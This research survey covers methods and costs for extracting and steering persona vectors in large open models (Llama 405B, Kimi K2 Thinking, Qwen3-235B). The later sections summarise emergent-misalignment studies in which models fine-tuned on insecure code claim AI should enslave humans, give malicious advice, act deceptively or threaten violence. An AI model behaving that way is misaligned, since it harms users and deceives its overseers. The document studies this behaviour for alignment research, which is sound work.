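Kimi K2: 2 × (32.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations

Llama 3.1 405B does about twelve times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2, but needs less than half the memory at the same precision.

A persona study can more than offset this by using a smaller design. Yoo and colleagues used 44 times fewer pairings of roles and questions than Lu and colleagues and recovered nearly the same Assistant Axis. A similar reduction may be possible at 405 billion parameters.

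### Reaching the activations from a laptop

Most researchers don't have two servers available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, even though much better open models were available. The paper attributes this to engineering difficulty as well as cost. Beyond about 70 billion parameters, a researcher has to split the model across machines and then make the experiment work with the split.

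NNsight is a free Python library for describing experiments on a model's internal states. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded service that keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs and runs those experiments for many users.

Suppose a researcher wants to steer Llama 405B at layer 40 and measure the projection at layer 60. She writes a few lines of ordinary PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. The code adds αv to the output of layer 40, takes the dot product with the persona vector at layer 60 and marks the result with a save command. NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph instead of running them on her laptop. The graph lists the operations and where each one reads from or writes to the model.

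Her laptop sends this graph and the prompt to NDIF as a small text file. NDIF has split the weights of Llama 405B across many GPUs. Each GPU receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters. The service runs the model with her operations inserted at the right points, collects the results on one machine and notifies her laptop, which downloads the values she marked. The weights never leave the cluster, and her changes don't affect anyone else's run.

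An operation in the graph can't change an earlier layer using a value that the model computes later in the same pass. Activation capping satisfies this restriction because it reads the projection at a layer and corrects it at that same layer.

Averaging on the cluster also keeps the download small. One activation in Llama 405B has 16,384 numbers and takes up about 33 KB. For the 330,000 role-playing responses in the Assistant Axis design, one average per response at one layer would come to about 11 GB. Downloading every token's activation instead would come to over 3 TB if the responses averaged 300 tokens.

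Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, has this kind of transfer overhead during the experiment because it sends the activations to the user's computer and back for each change. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster than Petals for such work. NDIF was also faster than loading a model on one's own cluster, and its communication delay stayed roughly constant as models grew. However, the speed tests against a private cluster only included models of up to 66 billion parameters, so they don't show how long a large study of Llama 405B would take.

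### What the service hosts in 2026

NDIF recruited outside testers for Llama 405B in December 2024. By spring 2026 it offered free access to several sizes of Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek-R1 models, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also lists gpt-oss-20b and offers to load other models on demand.

A copy of the service's home page from June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, marks the 8B and 70B Llamas as "hot" and Llama 405B and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". "Warm" presumably means that the service has to load the model before use. Limited GPU memory may be the reason. NDIF had one server with eight H200 GPUs, which hold 141 GB each, and six servers with smaller GPUs. The H200 server has about 1,128 GB of GPU memory in total, enough for Llama 405B at two bytes per parameter but not for DeepSeek-R1 as well.

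The Llama 405B on that list is the base version. Researchers can use it to test whether persona directions exist before post-training, but to study the Assistant they also need the chat version, which they might have to request.

NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded GPUs to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but anyone can use NNsight on their own machines.

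### Steering Llama 405B with ordinary concepts

No one appears to have published persona vectors or an Assistant Axis for Llama 405B. The closest work at this size is on introspection, and it involves reading and changing activations.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether models can detect when someone has altered their internal state. They used Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B and built a vector for each of 821 nouns, such as *bread* and *conspiracy*. Each vector was the activation on a prompt about the noun minus the activation on a neutral prompt, the same kind of subtraction that gives a persona vector. They told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the vector to the residual stream, and asked the model whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

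Steering with these vectors worked on Llama. With injection at layer 30 of 126, the model reported an injected thought in 31.7% of coherent responses and named the right noun in 12.9%. It reported none in 50 trials without an injection. With injection at layer 70, the detection rate fell to 4.3%. These rates exclude incoherent responses, and at some layers the results include settings where as few as 5% of responses were coherent.

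The usable range of α was narrow. Llama needed an α of 7 to 10 before it reported injections at a useful rate, and at 11, injections in the later layers left almost no coherent output. Coherence also dropped sharply for injections around layers 50 to 60, just below the middle of the network. Lu and colleagues took most of their persona measurements at the middle layer, so steering there may need to be weaker in Llama 405B. Capping might harm coherence less, since it moves an activation only as far as the floor.

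To check that steering didn't simply make the models say yes, Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 unrelated questions while injecting ten of the nouns, with 750 trials per question. Llama never said that it was human or that it had a physical form, though some of its responses were probably gibberish, which would also keep the count of yes answers down. Vectors for ordinary nouns evidently did little to disturb the Assistant's account of itself, whereas steering away from the Assistant led Qwen 3 32B to claim a human birthplace. A persona study at 405B could use the noun vectors as a control, to show that a change of character comes from the persona direction and not from any large disturbance.

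Another control weakens the introspection result. The steered model read a transcript of a different model and was asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way, yet at many layers steered models said yes about as often as they did about themselves. At those layers, the answers reflect the form of the question more than introspection. Researchers who steer a large model towards a persona should therefore be wary of asking it whether it feels different. It is safer to have a judge score its behaviour, as in the standard recipe.

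The models were also poor at naming the injected noun. Llama's most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 21.3% of its wrong guesses and 74.8% of Qwen's. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. When they placed the noun in the model's own earlier turn, Llama's rate of correct naming at layer 40 rose from 8.1% to 17.4%, while its detection rate rose only from 28.7% to 36.5%. This supports their conclusion, but the evidence is weaker for Llama because two of their four experiments used only Qwen.

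*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, ran the original version of this experiment on several models, including the closed model Claude Opus 4.1. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors before the model detected them, and it then named unrelated things such as "mirror" and "water". Lindsey suspected that it was making these up. Claude and Llama 405B thus show the same broad pattern of detecting an injection and then guessing badly. This is some evidence that activation findings can carry over between closed and open models from different developers, although it concerns nouns and not characters.

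Cost keeps most such work at smaller sizes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a similar question mainly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, chosen partly because extensive experiments on it were affordable, and ran only limited replications at 70 and 72 billion parameters.

### Tracking what a character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models keep track of what each character in a story knows. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe is in the cup?" is "unknown".

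The researchers ran pairs of stories through the model and copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If copying an activation changes the answer in the way a proposed mechanism predicts, that activation probably carries the relevant information. The results suggested that Llama 3 70B labels each character, object and drink by its order in the story, works out the label of the right drink, then looks back to find the drink with that label. Copying the final token's activation between layers 34 and 52 changed which drink the model looked up. Copying it after layer 56 transferred the drink itself. The researchers also applied the analysis to Llama 405B through NNsight, storing each parameter in one byte.

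They also compared models of different sizes using only their outputs:

| Model | Accuracy when characters can't see each other | Accuracy when the story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

The big improvement comes between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 405B does slightly better than the 70B model on the harder task and worse on the easier one. If playing a character depends on knowing what that character could know, a 70B model may be a fairly good guide to larger models, and an 8B model a poor one. This is only suggestive, because following a character's beliefs in a short story is a much narrower skill than speaking as that character.

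### Two Assistants from one base model

Meta released the base weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so other developers could post-train it differently. Nous Research did so with Hermes 3 405B. Phala's *Nous*, a vendor's page for Hermes 3 405B, describes the model as a full-parameter fine-tune of the base model that gives the user a lot of control, and advertises better role-playing than Hermes 2.

Researchers therefore have two Assistants with the same pre-training, one from Meta and the other Nous's Hermes. They could extract an Assistant Axis from each and compare both with the base model. If the role vectors matched but the default Assistants did not, that would support the view that pre-training supplies the characters and post-training selects one. Hermes might also leave its default persona more readily, given its emphasis on user control. No one seems to have made this comparison, which would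 avoid the expense of training a new character into a model this large.

### An old model with no successor

Llama 405B is more than two years old and no longer competitive, even though it was trained with more compute than the other open models. If it failed to stay in character through a day of programming, for example, researchers would learn little about a model that can do that work.

Llama 3.1 405B has no dense successor of its size. Meta moved to mixture-of-experts designs with Llama 4, and the largest open releases since then have also used experts. Researchers can compare Llama 3.1 405B with smaller dense models, but they can't track how dense models of this size change with newer kinds of post-training.

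Commercial interest is also fading. LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* lists six hosts that no longer offer the model, including Together AI, which retired it in February 2026. Several others still sell access, but ordinary access returns only text. Anyone with enough hardware can still run the downloaded weights, so experiments on them will remain repeatable even as the model falls further behind the systems people use.

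## Kimi K2 Thinking: the cost of recording activations at a trillion parameters

Newer open models are larger than Llama 405B, and recording their activations is much harder. They run at a useful speed only on software that rearranges the work, which makes it difficult to tell which activation belongs to which token. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most detailed public account of solving this problem. It describes how Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model that Moonshot AI built on Kimi K2. The figures are Goodfire's own, and no outside group appears to have repeated the run.

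Goodfire wanted the activations for training a sparse autoencoder. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two earlier autoencoders trained on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Persona researchers face the same engineering problems but need to store far less data. Most of their costs come from generating the model's responses.

### Prefill and decode

An inference server is a program that runs a language model at high speed for many requests at once. It handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are all available at the start. In decode, it generates the response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Decode is much slower per token because the GPUs must fetch the weights of the active experts from memory at every step, and each step produces only one token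 per request.

Researchers can compute the activations for a finished text in prefill, even if the model wrote the text in decode. They join the prompt and the response into one prompt and run it through the model once. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so this run should give the same values as the original, apart from small rounding differences. Goodfire prepared all its text in advance and used only prefill.

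The replay has to contain exactly the tokens that were in the model's context, which takes some care with reasoning models. By default, Moonshot AI's later model Kimi K2.6 does not keep the reasoning from earlier turns. It therefore writes its first answer with the first reasoning trace in context and its second answer without it. A single pass over the whole conversation can't reproduce both contexts, so a study of persona drift would need to replay each turn separately.

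### Why ordinary hooks fail

In a small experiment, a researcher records activations with a hook, a function that saves a layer's output each time the layer runs. Goodfire lists four features of fast inference servers that interfere with hooks.

- **Merged batches.** A 50-token text normally produces a table with 50 rows, one for each token. A server merges requests as they arrive, so texts of 50, 400 and 120 tokens become one table of 570 rows. An ordinary hook saves the table but not the boundaries. If a researcher averaged over the wrong rows, she would mix a pirate's response with a lawyer's.
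- **Split prompts.** The server cuts long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate passes. The activations for one long reasoning trace can therefore arrive in several pieces.
- **Divided weights.** Kimi K2 Thinking runs across eight GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights. Partway through a layer, a GPU has only its own contribution to the result. If two GPUs compute (1, 2) and (3, −1), the true output is (4, 1), but a hook in the wrong place saves (1, 2). After the GPUs add their results together, a hook on every GPU saves the same activation eight times.
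- **Pre-recorded GPU programs.** To save time, the server records a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and runs it again and again. A hook that saves activations only for certain requests is hard to fit into a fixed sequence.

### How Goodfire copied the activations out

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, to capture the residual stream just after the expert block adds its output. By then the GPUs have already summed their partial results, so the recording code doesn't have to combine them. Lu and colleagues recorded activations at the same point in each layer for the Assistant Axis study, so vectors from Goodfire's method would be comparable with theirs in that respect. Goodfire didn't support pre-recorded GPU programs because they mostly speed up decoding.

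The remaining difficulty was moving the data. If the GPUs had to wait while each activation travelled to the disk, the server would lose most of its speed. Goodfire split the work into steps that run at the same time:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a reserved part of its own memory, which is quick, and carries on with the model.
2. The server adds a short note to a queue, recording where the copy is, which tokens it covers and how to tell when it is complete.
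3. A separate thread on the CPU reads the note, waits for the copy to finish and moves it to ordinary memory.
4. Another thread cuts the merged table back into individual texts, works out each token's position in its original document, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

### Checking Goodfire's figures

Goodfire recorded one layer and reports that the compressed data took up about 33 TB. Kimi K2 Thinking has a residual-stream width of 7,168, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and each number normally takes two bytes:

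3 × 10⁹ tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 43 TB

Compression would therefore have saved about 23%, which is plausible for this kind of data.

The reported speed was 14,000 tokens a second on one server, or node, with eight GPUs. Ten nodes would need

3 × 10⁹ / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

This matches the time Goodfire gives, just under six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

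At 14,000 tokens a second, one layer produces about 200 MB of activations a second on each node, which a single fast drive can handle. All 61 layers would produce about 12 GB a second, so recording every layer for every token would need a much more expensive storage system or a slower run.

Goodfire used the resulting sparse autoencoder to steer Kimi K2 Thinking, including partway through a reasoning trace. Goodfire presents this as a demonstration and doesn't describe the implementation. The demonstration is good evidence that steering works at a trillion parameters, but persona researchers can't learn from it how often steering succeeds or how much it harms the model's other abilities.

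### Persona vectors need only averages

A sparse autoencoder has to learn many features, some of them rare, so it needs individual activations from a huge amount of text. A persona vector is a difference between two averages, so the server can add each activation to a running total and then discard it.

One average at every layer of Kimi K2 Thinking takes up very little space:

61 layers × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.87 MB

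Even if all 275 roles in the Assistant Axis study had both a full and a partial vector, the 550 vectors would take up about 480 MB at two bytes per number, or 960 MB at four. Four bytes is safer for running totals over many values.

Researchers might want to keep one average activation per layer for each response, so that they can change the judge's threshold later without running the model again. For all 330,000 responses in the Assistant Axis design, these averages would take about 290 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. Saving every token's activations at every layer would take about 87 TB if the responses averaged 300 tokens.

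Replaying the responses is also quick. At Goodfire's speed, 330,000 responses of 300 tokens would take one node about two hours:

(330,000 × 300) / 14,000 ≈ 7,100 seconds

If the system prompts and questions add 100 tokens per response, the total time would rise to about 2.6 hours, though the server can save some of the added time by reusing prompts it has already processed.

Reasoning traces add more to the replay time. With a trace of 4,000 tokens before each answer, the replay would take about 28 hours. That length is a guess for conversational questions. Actual traces could be much longer, since Moonshot allowed Kimi K2 Thinking up to 96,000 thinking tokens on some mathematics tests, and the replay time rises in proportion to trace length.

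### Generating and judging the responses

The model has to generate a response before anyone can replay it. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Usage Guide* reports a speed test on a node with eight H200 GPUs. The node generated 486 tokens a second with the standard settings and 695 with the key-value cache split across the GPUs. Peak rates were 2,100 and 2,618 tokens a second, respectively. The prompts were 8,000 tokens long and the responses averaged only about 400, so the node spent much of its time processing prompts.

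SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* (2026) tested two later Kimi models with the same basic design. On the same kind of node, again with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, 64 simultaneous users each received about 16.7 tokens a second, or 1,070 in total. Persona prompts are much shorter and should allow faster generation, so 1,000 tokens a second is a cautious planning figure.

At that speed, generating the 330,000 responses would take about 27 hours without reasoning traces, compared with two hours to replay them. With 4,000-token traces, it would take 394 hours, or more than 16 days on one node. Even at vLLM's higher peak rate, generating them with traces would take over six days.

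Long traces can also reduce the number of responses a node can generate at once, because the server must keep intermediate results for every earlier token. In vLLM's test with the standard settings, the node had room for about 715,000 tokens, enough for roughly 1,800 sequences of 400 tokens but only about 160 of 4,400. The setting that spreads these intermediate results across the GPUs raised the limit to 5.7 million tokens and is probably worth using for any persona study with traces.

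A judge model then has to sort the responses. Lu and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small closed model, for their role-playing responses. If a research group used Kimi itself, and the instructions, question and answer came to 1,000 tokens per judgment, the judge would process 330 million tokens. The node in vLLM's test processed about 10,000 input tokens a second while also generating output, so the judging would take around nine hours, several times as long as replaying the answers without traces. A smaller judge would be faster, and researchers could save replay time by judging first and replaying only the responses that pass.

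The smaller design that Yoo and colleagues used would shorten all of these times. Kimi K2 Thinking would answer their 1,500 pairings of roles and questions in about 7.5 minutes without traces and 1.8 hours with them. They tested the design only on a dense 32-billion-parameter model, so a pilot on Kimi should extract the axis twice from separate samples and check that the two axes agree.

Researchers could also avoid the reasoning traces by using Kimi K2.6 with its thinking mode turned off. Kimi K2.6 has the same number of layers and the same width as Kimi K2 Thinking. This setup would match the conditions of the Assistant Axis study more closely, but it would leave out the behaviour that makes these models new.

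### Steering sweeps

Steering experiments can't use replay to save time. When a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, the model may choose a different next token, which may change every later token. The model therefore has to generate new text from the beginning for each combination of layer and steering strength.

Lu and colleagues' test of how readily a model takes on a role gives a sense of the scale. It combined 50 roles with four system prompts and five questions, which makes 1,000 responses for each steering setting. A sweep over ten layers and eight strengths has 80 settings:

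80 settings × 1,000 responses × 300 tokens = 24 million tokens

At 1,000 tokens a second, this takes about 6.7 hours, or about 96 hours with 4,000-token traces. Sweeping all 61 layers at eight strengths would take more than three weeks with traces. Activation capping has even more possible settings because it uses a range of layers and a floor. Published timings for steering sweeps come from much smaller models, so these estimates are untested.

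A more sensible approach would start with the recorded averages, which show how well each layer separates the Assistant from other characters. Researchers can use them to compare layers without generating new text. They could then try five strengths at each of three promising layers, with 100 prompts per setting. This needs only 1,500 responses, which would take under two hours even with traces. The method could miss a good setting, since the layer where a direction is easiest to read is not always the best place to steer. Testing a few settings at other layers would reduce that risk and take little extra time.

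### Four-bit weights

Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 594 GB, compared with about 1 TB for Kimi K2 Instruct, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. It is smaller because Moonshot stores the expert weights in INT4, which uses four bits per weight and so allows only 16 values. Each group of weights shares a scale that multiplies these values to give them a suitable range. If the scale is 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, with an error of 0.034.

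Persona researchers need to know whether these rounding errors change the activations. Most compressed models are trained at high precision and rounded afterwards, so their activations differ from those of the original. Moonshot instead used quantization-aware training, which continues training with the rounding in place so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot also tested the model in INT4. The low-precision version is therefore the one Moonshot intended people to use, and its activations are the right ones to study.

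The compression applies only to stored weights, so the activations keep a higher precision. Researchers can unpack the weights into a 16-bit format if their software requires it. The unpacked weights would take up roughly 2 TB and would not regain the lost detail, since the weight that became 0.2 would remain 0.2.

The INT4 format matters when researchers compare models. If the Assistant Axis in Kimi K2 Thinking differs from the one in Kimi K2 Instruct, the difference could come from the reasoning training or from the change in precision. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect of rounding by compressing Kimi K2 Instruct in the same way and extracting its axis again. The estimate would be rough because that model never trained with INT4 weights.

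A second round of compression is more worrying. SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 cost 2.7 to 2.95 times less to run on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs than on H200s, but only after their weights were converted to NVFP4, another four-bit format. This conversion changes weights that Moonshot trained to work in INT4, and it could also send some tokens to different experts.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how either format affects persona vectors in a Kimi model. A fairly simple test would be to replay the same responses through the INT4 and NVFP4 versions, extract a persona vector from each, and compare the two by cosine similarity. Researchers should also compare two INT4 vectors extracted from separate halves of the responses, because the change of format matters only if it moves the vector by more than sampling noise does.

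If the difference turned out to be small, a group could generate responses with the cheaper NVFP4 version and run them through the original model. The activations would come from the original weights, even though a slightly different model had generated the text.

### Tools for reading and steering large models

Goodfire had to make its own changes to an inference server, but researchers now have several open tools for vLLM. The most useful for persona work is probably *vLLM-Lens*, available from a UK government code repository. It can record and steer the residual stream while the model generates, and it works across several nodes. It also tracks which tokens belong to which request, as Goodfire needed to do.

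Each request to vLLM-Lens can have its own steering instructions. The *vLLM-lens* page on PyPI, which lists Alan Cooney as the developer, shows how to set the layer, strength and token positions. A researcher could therefore run many settings from a sweep in one batch and keep the GPUs busy. Activation capping, which depends on each projection, would probably need a small addition to the code.

The developers tested vLLM-Lens by running three lie-detection probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, on 371 examples. The run took 4 minutes 26 seconds for Kimi K2.5 on four nodes with four H100 GPUs each, and 1 minute 58 seconds for Gemma 3 27B on two GPUs. The trillion-parameter Kimi model used about 18 times as much GPU time as Gemma, but still only a little over one GPU-hour.

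In another test, on a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM and eight times faster than hooks in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models. It was also over ten times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight available at the time. But the developers had optimised vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the tests, and a newer version of NNsight matched its speed in an early trial on one GPU.

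vLLM itself can save activations from version 0.18.0 onwards, as Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains. The feature saves activations only for prompt tokens, so it suits replay. It does not steer, and the documented version runs on only one node, though that node can have several GPUs. It also writes every token's activation to disk. For 330,000 responses with 4,000-token traces, one layer would come to about 20 TB, so researchers would need to average each file and delete it as they went. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* lists offline analysis of a model's internals among its uses, though the main reason for building it was to train small models that speed up generation.

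Other tools cover cases that vLLM's own feature leaves out. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) introduced DMI-Lib, which records activations in decode as well as prefill, according to *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by its developers, ProjectDMX. DMI-Lib can also record values inside the attention and expert blocks. The system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records activations across several GPUs and can steer at multiple layers in the same run, as capping requires.

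Researchers should use the same software throughout a study if they can. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the activations in Transformers and vLLM can cause errors. A persona vector from one program might still work in the other, but a fixed threshold such as the floor in activation capping could be slightly too high or too low.

### The price in dollars

The cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H200 to $5.40 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, a node with eight H200s would cost $43.20 an hour. The table uses this price, Goodfire's replay speed and a generation speed of 1,000 tokens a second. It leaves out the cost of judging, set-up time and failed runs. Goodfire doesn't say in its post which GPUs it used, so replay on H200s could be somewhat faster or slower.

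| Job | Cost without traces | Cost with 4,000-token traces |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 330,000 responses | $1,190 | $17,000 |
| Replay 330,000 responses | $85 | $1,220 |
| Generate 1,500 responses | $5 | $77 |
| Steering sweep with 80 settings | $290 | $4,130 |

By the same method, Goodfire's 3-billion-token run would cost about $2,600. A full Assistant Axis study with reasoning traces would cost several times as much, almost entirely because Kimi would have to generate the responses. Without traces, it would cost about half as much as Goodfire's run. A small academic group could afford the reduced design with or without traces, and a researcher's time getting the software to work would probably cost more than the GPUs.

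These prices will soon be out of date. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H200 rental prices had risen 160% since January, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Advertised prices can also be higher than what customers pay. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, about 29% above the transaction price of $2.74.

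SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running an H200 costs $1.41 an hour. At that rate, a university or company that owns its GPUs would spend about $4,400 to generate all 330,000 responses with traces, but the job would still occupy the node for more than two weeks.

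## Qwen3-235B: persona geometry in a large mixture-of-experts model

Recording a large model's activations is affordable, but few groups have done it to study personas. Costa and Vicente did so with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, to find out what happens to the characters a model can play when harmful training makes its Assistant persona misaligned.

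### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned (further trained) chat models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehavior caused by training on narrow harmful data.

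In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote that it would end the friendship after fine-tuning on secure code, but that it would confront the person with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

One explanation, from the persona selection hypothesis, is that malicious characters write code with hidden flaws, so training on such code moves the Assistant towards those characters. Costa and Vicente call this assistant-persona reweighting. They propose that the model also undergoes persona-model collapse, in which it gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping each one consistent. If only the Assistant has changed, a model told to play a tour guide should play it much as before, whereas persona-model collapse should make all its characters cruder and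 less stable.

### The questionnaire experiment

Costa and Vicente tested two closed models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and two open mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They compared three versions of each: the original chat model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. The secure-code version is a control, since any fine-tuning on code might change how a model answers.

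They first asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment, original | Alignment, secure | Alignment, insecure | Coherence, original | Coherence, secure | Coherence, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
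| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered alignment in all four models. Training on secure code, the control, did almost no harm to the GPT models, but it lowered Qwen3-235B's alignment by 11 points and its coherence by more than half. This complicates the activation study, because Qwen3-235B's control model is itself damaged.

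The main test used role-play. Each version played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answered the 30 scored items of a standard questionnaire on moral values. One item says that all children need to learn respect for authority. The model rated its agreement from 0 to 5, and the researchers repeated every question ten times:

100 characters × 30 items × 10 repeats = 30,000 answers per version

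### More extreme and less consistent characters

After fine-tuning on insecure code, all four models gave answers at the ends of the scale more often. GPT-4o originally gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers. That share rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Costa and Vicente measured the size of such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

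D = Σ P(r) × log₂(P(r) / Q(r))

Here P(r) is the share of answers with rating r in the original model, and Q(r) is the share after fine-tuning. A simplified version with only two categories, end ratings and middle ratings, gives a feel for the numbers. For GPT-4o after insecure code:

0.19 × log₂(0.19 / 0.73) + 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.27) ≈ 0.91 bits

The same sum for secure code gives 0.26 bits.

With all six ratings, the mean divergence from the original models was 2.03 bits after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.57 bits after fine-tuning on secure code. These averages compare every original model with every fine-tune, including fine-tunes of other models. Comparing each model only with its own fine-tunes is cleaner, and in that comparison insecure code moved the answers 3.0 to 5.2 times as far as secure code did.

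The spread between characters also grew. For each item, the researchers took the standard deviation of the 100 characters' average ratings, then averaged over the 30 items. This measure rose by 70% on average after insecure code, with increases of 37% to 112%. The larger spread follows from the extreme answers, so it is not really separate evidence of a collapse. If a nurse and a soldier used to rate a statement 2 and 3 and now rate it 0 and 5, they are further apart even though their answers are less nuanced.

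Consistency is more informative, because a character could give extreme answers and still repeat them reliably. Costa and Vicente defined it as 1 divided by the average standard deviation across the ten repeats. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, which corresponds to repeated answers varying four times as much. But it also fell by 60% after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The extra loss from insecure code averaged 15 percentage points and appeared in all four models.

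Disagreements between repeated answers were also larger after insecure code. When answers differed, the gap was two points or more in 49% to 74% of cases, whereas after secure code it was a single point in 67% to 71% of cases. After insecure code, GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart for 109 of its 3,000 character-item pairs, compared with two after secure code and none in the original model.

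A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four models did detectably worse on a sample of 228 general-knowledge questions after training on insecure code. All three versions of GPT-4o also made no errors when looking up a number in a shuffled table and returning it in the questionnaire's format. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a personality questionnaire, where its spread rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code.

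Other harmful data had weaker effects. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. The spread rose by only 4% to 16%, and several of those increases were small compared with their margins of error. These runs used a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) and larger batches, which may partly explain the weaker effects.

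### Where the open and closed models agree

All three measures moved in the same direction in the two closed models and the two open ones. This is the most useful result for studying open models in place of closed ones. OpenAI and Alibaba trained their models separately, and Costa and Vicente fine-tuned them on different platforms, yet fine-tuning on insecure code had the same broad effect on role-play. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the current frontier, so the agreement is better evidence about older closed models than about the latest ones.

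The models agreed less when they answered as themselves. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated nearly all of the questionnaire's moral values highly, from care to purity. Qwen3-235B did so to a lesser degree, and Qwen3.5-397B still rated purity lower than the rest.

Costa and Vicente also fine-tuned a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which didn't fit the pattern. Both fine-tuned versions answered most of the open-ended questions with code, and only 18 of the insecure version's 240 answers could be scored. The model's consistency fell by about 35% after either kind of training, with no extra loss from insecure code. They reasonably left it out of the main analysis because the control was almost as badly affected, but this means the agreement holds only among models that were still usable after fine-tuning.

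### Counting the directions between characters

For the activation study, the researchers prompted all three versions of Qwen3-235B to play 1,000 different characters, with one prompt per character. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, which gave 1,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each of the model's 94 layers.

The Assistant Axis is a single direction, whereas Costa and Vicente wanted to know how many directions the characters spread over. They used the participation ratio. First, they subtracted the average of the 1,000 vectors from each one. Each principal component of the remaining variation has a variance, λ. The participation ratio is

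PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and n if the variance is spread equally over n directions. With four directions whose variances are 4, 4, 1 and 1:

PR = 10² / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100 / 34 ≈ 2.9

The first two directions do most of the work and the other two add a little, so the characters spread over roughly three directions. With variances of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is still 10, but most of it lies along one direction:

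PR = 10² / (64 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 100 / 65.5 ≈ 1.5

Costa and Vicente chose the participation ratio because it doesn't change when the same vector is added to every character or when all the differences between characters are scaled equally. If insecure code only pushed every character the same distance in an "evil" direction, the ratio wouldn't change.

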